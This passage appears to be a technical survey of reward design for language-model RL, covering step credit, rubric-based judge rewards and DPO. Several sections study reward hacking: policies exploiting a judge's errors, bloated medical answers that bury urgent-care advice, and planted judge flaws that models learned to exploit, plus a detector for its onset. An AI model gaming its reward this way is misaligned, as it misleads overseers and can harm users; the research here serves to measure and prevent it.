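Here s is the state before a move and s′ the state after it. The *potential* Φ can be any function that scores states, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards, with 1 meaning no discount. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some task.

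For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for an answer sum to Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the total rewards of all answers to the same prompt change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that tasks of finite length need the final potential to be zero, and that the result still holds if the potential changes during training.

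Step credit has the same form, with the estimated value as the potential, but as normally used it doesn't meet the condition, because a finished answer has a value of 1 if it is right, and the condition requires 0. This is harmless by itself, since it only counts the final reward twice. The more important difference is that the theorem concerns rewards, and a policy-gradient method weights each step by the total of all the rewards that come after it. Step credit instead uses each change in estimated value directly as the weight of its own step. Singh and colleagues make the same point with a two-token answer whose credits of +1 and −1 add up to zero but still produce a nonzero update.

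If the values in the table were used as the theorem requires, each step's weight would be the final reward minus the value before the step. The three parts of the failed answer would get −0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, so none of them would be reinforced. The potential would then act as a baseline that depends on the text so far. Such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged even if the values are badly wrong, whereas step credit is accurate only if the values are.

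In a small pilot by Singh and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on how they used step scores from a frozen 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which is trained to judge individual steps. When they used the scores as rewards, the policy stopped boxing its answers and accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary GRPO. Adding the reward for correct answers didn't prevent the collapse. When they used the same model as a baseline instead, accuracy was within half a point of ordinary GRPO. Each setting had only three runs, but the drop to 4.3% is hard to attribute to chance.

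Claims that a step reward is safe because it is potential-based need checking. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) makes this claim for a model that scores reasoning. The theorem on potential-based rewards doesn't support the claim, because the model's step rewards add up to the score of the finished answer, which differs between answers.

### The cost of continuations

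Singh and colleagues compared training methods at equal compute in 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Many runs tested how to choose prompts, and the equal-compute tests of credit for intermediate steps used only the four Qwen models. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with numeric answers. They cut each response at five fixed positions, sampled four continuations from each cut, and added the resulting credit to the GRPO advantage.

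Step credit scored 1.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower when both had generated the same number of tokens. Each answer needed 20 continuations, which were on average about half as long as a full answer. They therefore added roughly ten answers' worth of text and made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, step credit made 50 updates and ordinary GRPO made 584.

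A repeat with twelve new random seeds also tried fewer continuations. The table shows accuracy relative to ordinary GRPO, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates made | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

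The gap is smaller at equal training time because continuations take little time for their length. The software generates them in large batches and never trains on them. Using one continuation instead of four barely lowers accuracy per update, which fits the finding that continuations add little noise.

These comparisons stopped when step credit had used up its token budget, well before ordinary GRPO had. A further study allowed longer answers and gave every method as much time as ordinary GRPO needed to use its full token budget. Step credit then trailed ordinary GRPO by 3.3 points with four continuations and by 1.1 with one, though the 1.1-point difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from −2.8 to +0.5). Also training on the continuations, so that they weren't wasted, left step credit 5.2 points behind.

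Singh and colleagues avoided continuations by predicting the values with a simple regression on the policy's internal activations. With these predictions as a baseline, the policy was 0.7 points ahead for the same number of tokens. But fitting the regression added almost a quarter to the training time, and for the same training time the policy was 0.7 points behind.

These results are strong evidence against one kind of step credit on small models with short answers, since it also did worse at equal tokens on three other Qwen models and on school mathematics. They are weaker evidence about step credit in general. Answers were limited to 768 tokens at most, and the main experiment's limit of 380 cut off 73% of the untrained model's answers, so in every run the model was partly learning to finish within the limit. An earlier method, VinePPO, reached PPO's peak accuracy in as little as a third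 of the time, using nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues changed much of that setup in the version they tested. Step credit might also help more with very long answers, where a single advantage for thousands of tokens is a cruder signal, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### A favourable gradient test while accuracy falls

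Giving step credit too much weight can also lower accuracy. In a separate study with a higher learning rate and only 32 updates, Singh and colleagues multiplied the step credit by a weight before adding it to the advantage. Accuracy was within 3 points of ordinary GRPO with weights of 1 or less, but ended 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5.

A gradient test did not detect this. The test takes the part of the update that couldn't come from reweighting whole answers and compares its direction with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. A score of 1 means the two directions agree perfectly. Before training, the score averaged 0.84 for step credit and about 0 for the same credits shuffled within each answer. In two high-weight runs that the researchers followed closely, the score stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, even as accuracy in one of them fell from 25% to 12%.

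Answer length hardly changed, but entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a low weight. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy over-optimised the step credit, though they don't establish the cause. Large weights alone don't seem to explain the drop in performance, because at a weight of 4 the real credits lowered it by 7.4 points more than the shuffled ones did.

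The test checks only the direction of an update at one point in training, so it can't show what many large updates will do. Its reference also comes from sampled continuations, which this study cut off after 200 tokens. If that limit made the step values wrong, the reference would probably be wrong in the same way, and the two would still agree.

Results were mixed on the larger models in this study. In 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no step-credit setting beat ordinary GRPO's average. Two pilot runs on a Phi-4 model gained 8 and 9 points, but each setting was run only once, so these gains only justify further testing.

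### Matching steps to a reference solution

Some methods score steps without continuations. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the calculations in each answer with those in a written solution and used the share that matched as the reward. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K with this reward reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when trained with a reward for only the final answer.

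The method combines the matches into one score for the whole answer, so no step gets its own credit, although the paper describes this as process supervision. It is closer to rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes, and the result doesn't contradict that of Singh and colleagues.

The gain in accuracy came with worse reasoning on a sample of 45 questions. GPT-4o labeled the errors, and the table gives two other measures from the same sample.

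| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid answers | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Matching steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

After training with a reward for matching steps, the model produced a smaller share of matching steps than before. Its answers also became longer and more repetitive, despite a penalty for excessive length. The abstract says step rewards made reasoning more valid, but this is true only of the mixed reward in the last row. A mixture with 10% for steps scored 49.3%, below either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the two signals, but they report only one accuracy figure per reward, so the lower score may be due to chance.

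### Step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only in groups where the verifier rejects every answer. It applies ordinary GRPO to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. All-wrong groups are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct answer for 45.6% of MATH prompts before training, and for 39.9% after a full pass through the data.

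Monte Carlo values would help little here. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, all four continuations from a step fail 96% of the time, so nearly every step gets zero credit. Singh and colleagues tried step credit on problems where 89% of groups had uniform results, and it averaged 4.3 points below ordinary GRPO over three runs. VeriGate instead uses a process reward model, which can score a step even when no answer succeeds.

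The method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Steps with above-average totals become positive examples, even though every answer is wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling all the totals by the same amount has no effect, and argue that this makes the reward harder to exploit, but the proof doesn't cover answers with extra steps. Suppose one failed answer has two steps and another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The steps' advantages are −0.16 and −1.09 in the short answer, and +1.72, +0.78, −0.16 and −1.09 in the long one. The method favours the longer answer and its earlier steps, even though all the steps are equally good.

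Agrawal and colleagues report large gains in average accuracy across six benchmarks, about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Using the verifier whenever it can separate the answers is a sensible precaution. But the gate uses the step scorer only on the hardest problems, and in the paper's own comparison, the scorer's ratings matched correctness much less well on harder datasets. One of the scorers also has 7 billion parameters, so the smaller policy may be learning from a stronger model as well as from finer credit. As a useful control, Singh and colleagues suggest giving each failed answer its average step score, with no credit for individual steps. If that works equally well, the benefit comes from having any update at all.

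### Comparing two rewards at equal cost

A fair comparison should set a budget for each method in both generated tokens and GPU-hours. The token count should include continuations and discarded answers. DAPO, which discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward, ended 1.8 points behind ordinary GRPO on two small Qwen3 models once the discarded answers counted. GPU-hours should include any separate scoring model, which may generate no tokens but still takes time to run.

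A fair comparison also requires using the same verifier, prompts and test questions for both methods, and choosing the evaluation point in advance. Ordinary GRPO needs a well-chosen learning rate, because otherwise the new reward may only be making up for slow training.

Neither run should stop just because the other has reached its token limit. In the study with longer answers, the VinePPO-style method matched ordinary GRPO when it reached its token limit after 0.52 hours. When it ran for the full 1.29 hours that ordinary GRPO needed, it finished 1.1 points behind because its early progress had levelled off.

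Small gains take many runs to confirm. On Qwen3-1.7B, a six-seed improvement from choosing prompts, not from step credit, disappeared when Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 new seeds. A gradient test can help decide which rewards are worth that many runs. It correctly ranked step credit with one, two and four continuations when compared per generated token, but it overestimated accuracy for all five rewards they checked by 0.8 to 1.8 points, which is as large as the gains they were trying to detect.

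## Scores from a model judge with a rubric

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. A parent who asks about a baby's fever needs advice that is correct, complete and easy to act on, and two good replies may share almost no sentences. Developers can still train on such requests by writing a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A language model then judges whether each answer meets each criterion. The score gives partial credit, so an answer can again score well without doing what matters most. The judge also makes errors when it applies the criteria.

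### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard recipe. The judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Some rubrics also list things to avoid, such as recommending an unnecessary test, and an answer earns each item's weight by avoiding it. GRPO then compares the scores within a group as it would any other scores.

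Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get urgent medical care and 2 points each for listing warning signs, recommending fluids and explaining how to take a temperature, for a total of 11. An answer that covers the three minor points but never mentions urgent care scores 6/11, or 0.55. An answer that only tells the parent to get urgent care scores 5/11, or 0.45. In a group with four answers of each kind, GRPO gives the first kind an advantage of +1 and the second −1, so the update makes the model less likely to give the essential advice to get urgent care.

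### Negative samples without a right answer

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, studied the effects of positive and negative samples in open-ended question answering. They call an answer negative if its reward is below the mean reward of the four answers sampled for the same question, and positive otherwise. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on two Chinese medical collections, RJUA (urology cases) and CMD (questions from patients). Their reward combines a format check, word overlap with a reference answer, a second model's rating of how close the two answers are in meaning, and a judge's score for the reasoning. It does not use a checklist of criteria.

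Training only on positive samples made entropy fall quickly and answers get shorter, while training only on negative samples kept entropy higher, made answers longer and raised the reward faster. Zeng and colleagues then held the weight on one type of sample at 1 and varied the other from 0.05 to 5. Changing the negative weight affected the reward much more than changing the positive one. A negative weight of 5 gave the highest reward, but the reward fluctuated a lot late in training. A positive weight of 5 made entropy collapse almost completely.

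The EAPO paper concludes that negative samples determine how good the policy can get and how much it explores, while positive samples determine whether training stabilizes. It recommends weighting negative samples about five times as heavily as positive ones. EAPO initially gives positive samples a weight of 0.2, then multiplies that weight by the ratio of current to initial entropy. The table gives the average of word overlap and similarity in meaning, for single answers and for the best of eight.

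| Positive weight, negative weight | Qwen3-8B, RJUA | Qwen3-8B, CMD | Qwen2.5-7B, RJUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (GRPO) | 0.655 | 0.503 | 0.657 |
| 1, 0 (positive only) | 0.635 | 0.457 | 0.624 |
| 0, 1 (negative only) | 0.662 | 0.521 | 0.614 |
| 0.1, 1 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.668 |
| 0.2, 1 | 0.672 | 0.508 | – |
| 1, 5 | 0.669 | 0.513 | – |
| EAPO | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.675 |

The evidence for a ratio of one to five is weak. That ratio did best on RJUA, but training only on negative samples did better on CMD. The runs that varied the negative weight went no higher than 5, so a larger weight might have done better. With Qwen3, EAPO scores below a fixed weight on both collections. Most of these gaps are also close to the noise, since a second run with both weights at 1 differed from the GRPO row by 0.007 on RJUA and 0.005 on CMD.

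The averages also leave out the judge's score, which follows a different pattern on CMD. It was 0.783 after positive-only training, 0.649 after GRPO and 0.544 after negative-only training. Negative samples helped the model resemble the reference answers but lowered the judge's score.

The effects on entropy and length match those that Tang and colleagues found in mathematics. The dependence on the model is also familiar, since negative-only training gave the lowest average on Qwen2.5-7B. But positive-only and negative-only training have the same average update only under a pass-or-fail reward, not under graded scores. If the mean score is 0.5, negative-only training makes no update for answers that score 0.6 or 0.9, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Positive-only training does, but it doesn't distinguish between answers that score 0.1 and 0.4. Negative-only training therefore teaches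 the policy to avoid poor answers, and starts to penalise mediocre ones only once the average has risen above them.

### Errors by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three stronger models rejected.

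With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. An audit before training would have made the problem look much smaller, because only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers were wrongly favourable. The errors are more concentrated among newly credited criteria, which are the ones the policy is learning to satisfy.

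The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but they were divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts would help with the first group, but it would also create more separate points for the policy to earn.

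Three strong judges are expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that uses only the policy. They sample answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less likely the policy is to write those answers without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly so. Because the policy is given the rubric directly, the check adds information that a record of verdicts lacks.

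### Omissions in the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained one. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

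On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and under 9% is on criteria that check that its claims are true or that it avoids something undesirable. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

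It is easy to list what a good answer should include, but very hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. Training a policy on a list of things to include therefore encourages longer answers. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The researchers did not test whether adding more criteria about what to avoid would change the result.

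### How the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. In its experiments, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on medical rubrics and was evaluated on two measures. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each example, the same kind the model trained on. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that groups of physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came in the first 50 steps.

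In one example, the advice to call emergency services first appears more than 2,000 characters into the answer. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. This test needs no training run, so anyone with a rubric and a judge can repeat it with little compute.

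The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the scoring combined them. One version sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Another had the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. The full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care.

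| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the loss (8.9 of 28.1 points), and shorter answers recovered almost none. A single overall score and a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group both did at least as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule, so that rule does not seem to be what helped. In all these versions, no criterion earns points on its own.

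The fever example shows why grouping only partly solves the problem. Suppose urgent care and warning signs form one group worth 7 points, and fluids and temperature form another worth 4. The last column of the table uses a different rule, which gives a score of 0 to any answer that omits urgent care.

| What the answer covers | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | Urgent care required |
|---|---|---|---|
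| Urgent care only | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The three minor points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Urgent care and warning signs | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Grouping the criteria widens the best answer's lead, but the answer that omits urgent care still scores higher than the one that mentions only urgent care. Requiring the essential point, urgent care, reverses that order. A score of zero then means that an answer missed the essential point, but if every sampled answer in a group misses it, they all score zero and the group produces no update.

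No version of the reward restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. This is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubric does not penalise unnecessary material and that adding the scores rewards it. A model trained to imitate the example answers supplied with the rubrics scored 66.3 for appropriateness, much higher than the rubric rewards achieved, with coverage similar to ProRubric's. That model lost 5 to 6 points on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge, but imitation is still worth trying before a rubric reward if a team already has good example answers.

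The result is clearest in medicine, where two judges compared answers without a rubric and both preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so it is hard to say whether training helped or harmed. In creative and practical writing, training with the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, for reasons that remain unclear.

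### Program checks for some criteria

Even when a program cannot check a whole answer, it can often check parts of it, such as a date or a count. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check rubric criteria of this kind for questions about images. A language model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy it. A model judge scores the remaining criteria, which made up about 39% of all criteria in the data used to train and test the scoring model.

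To test the scoring, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad answers and counted how often each setup gave them undeserved credit.

| Scoring setup | No final answer | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks, correct value hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Program checks, correct value visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 21.2% |

All three setups were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a test without deliberately bad answers would not have shown the difference. The program checks are also only as reliable as the model that extracts the values. On answers written to fool the scorer, criteria with a program check gave undeserved credit 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria the judge scored.

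The full system also sets the reward to zero when an answer clearly fails an essential criterion, like the last column of the fever table. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with it scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than the same model trained with pass-or-fail rewards. Yu and colleagues changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much the program checks contributed.

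### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for every answer in a group, so the comparison stays fair. Dropout is meant to stop a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from earning reward every time. Before any division by the standard deviation, it shrinks all advantages by the same factor on average, and so favours the same answers as before. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

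GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was used to track the results. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on new medical and science questions.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
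| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it, raising the late scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point, around step 200, would have given a score 10 points higher than the late average with dropout. Regular checks with a stronger judge to decide when to stop are therefore more useful than dropout. They also use that judge much less than scoring every reward with it would. Dropout can be combined with these checks, since it left the best scores about the same or slightly higher.

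Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, so dropping one criterion of a pair leaves the other to reward the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together worked even better than dropping criteria separately. They also found that giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group made results worse, with the medical score late in training falling to 27.0. They suggest that this weighting puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

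### Detecting when hacking begins

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to measure when reward hacking began. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Across four features and two sets of tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then made the feature more common.

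The researchers also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads sampled answers from the training log with their scores and rubrics. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and searches for the step where it took hold. The best version found the start of the hacking in all six runs, with a combined error of 120 steps. Monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure the detector's false-alarm rate. The detector also does not correct the hacking, so someone still has to stop the run or repair the reward.

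### Rubric scores compared with pass or fail

The main advantage of a rubric is that it separates answers that a pass-or-fail check would score the same. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that rewrites questions for a search engine. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question. They combined the rubric score with a graded measure of how highly the search engine ranked passages containing the answer. According to the paper, only the reward differed between the runs.

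| Method | Groups whose scores differ | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Prompted rewriting | – | 67.9% |
| Trained, pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Trained, graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Trained, graded search results and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The second column comes from a test before training. The rubric raised the share of useful groups only slightly, from 41.4% to 44.6%, but improved the search results by 2.1 points. It seems to have helped mainly by ranking the rewrites better. When a separate model wrote answers from those results, two judges not used in training also scored the answers slightly higher.

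The comparison is less favourable to rubrics than the 6-point lead over pass or fail suggests. All eight rewrites failed in only 18% of the groups under the pass-or-fail reward, so in about three quarters of the groups all eight must have succeeded. The check apparently accepted any rewrite that brought an answer into the top ten results, which was too easy. Checking only the top three would probably have produced more groups with an update, even without a rubric. The experiment also used public factual questions with known answers, so it does not directly test the specialist financial searches the method is meant for.

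### Combining judged and checked rewards

A single training run can use both checked and judged rewards. DeepSeek-R1's training used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and model-based rewards for general requests. A run can also apply both to the same answer, with limits that stop the judge's score from overriding the check.

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the policy itself to judge failed attempts at software repair. An attempt that passes the tests gets 1. The policy compares failed attempts in pairs, and each gets between −0.15 and +0.15 depending on how much progress the policy judges it to have made relative to the others. A failed attempt can therefore never earn more than a successful one. The policy sees the correct fix when judging, but not while working on the task.

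On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, this raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7% and of a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 35.5%. The second gain is within the variation between repeated tests. Random bonuses of the same size did not produce the same improvement, which suggests the judge's ranking contained useful information.

The limit of 0.15 applies to the reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove that limit from the update, just as it inflates a small formatting bonus. If all eight attempts fail, and four get +0.15 and four get −0.15, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four successes and four failures. Under RLOO they are only +0.17 and −0.17, so the judge's score affects the update much less than a test result does.

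## Learning from preferences between answers

A preference shows that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. Someone comparing two useless answers still picks one, and training treats the other as the negative example. The same happens with two excellent answers, so the negative example may be an answer the model should keep giving.

### Scores without a zero

Reward models usually learn from preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets

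P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If two answers score 2 and 1, the first wins with probability σ(1), or 73%. If they score 102 and 101, or −8 and −9, the probability is still 73%. Adding any constant to every score for a prompt changes no preference, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The data therefore does not determine where zero lies.

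To turn a reward model's scores into pass or fail, a developer has to choose a pass mark. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check with rules. With a pass mark of 1, 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones passed. A pass mark of 7 lowered those shares to 62% and 18%.

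GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the arbitrary constant and the need for a pass mark. But it then divides by the standard deviation, which in a group of two discards the size of the gap between the rewards. Each reward is half the gap away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. A gap of 0.01 means a 50.2% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 5 means a 99.3% chance, but both produce the same advantages. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are ±0.01 and ±5.

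### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 to train on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO takes a fixed collection of prompts, each with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimizes

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this training, and β sets the strength of the preference. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. An answer scores zero when it is as likely as it was before this training, but this zero point doesn't affect the loss, which uses only the difference between two scores.

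Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give the gradient as

∇L = −c · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)], with c = βσ(−βΔ)

Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight c, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as Δ grows.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that the loss can approach its minimum as the rejected answer's probability falls towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability. The table starts from the probabilities in their example, 0.4 and 0.1, and compares two outcomes with β = 0.1.

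| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer doubles | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.626 |
| Both answers fall | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.517 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it gives the chosen answer half as often as before and gives an answer outside the pair 80% of the time. The loss depends on ratios, so halving the rejected answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen answer's from 0.40 to 0.80.

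### When a step lowers the chosen answer

The loss permits this outcome but doesn't by itself cause it. If every answer had its own logit, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest alone, so the chosen answer would always gain probability. In a neural network, however, answers share weights. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that one small step with learning rate η changes the chosen answer's log-probability by about

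ηc · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

The chosen answer loses probability when g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This requires the rejected answer's gradient, g⁻, to be longer than the chosen answer's gradient, g⁺, and to point in a similar direction. In a run with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, ‖g⁺‖² was larger than g⁺ · g⁻ at first and later smaller, and the chosen answer's probability rose slowly and then fell.

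The difference between the two log-probabilities still grows at every small step. The difference between the probabilities themselves can shrink, however, when the chosen answer's probability is falling and the rejected answer's is already close to zero. This follows from Jian and colleagues' formulas, although they claim that the difference can't shrink.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the chosen answer *likelihood displacement*. They derived a score that predicts which pairs cause it. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

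H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score has the same form as the condition above, with the sign reversed, but needs only one pass of the model over the data. To test it, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. The higher a set's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in sets with low scores it rose. Word-for-word similarity between the two answers was not a useful predictor. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected answer, which fits the requirement for a longer gradient.

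### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues also trained models on one-token answers, using a single prompt in each run. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
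| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

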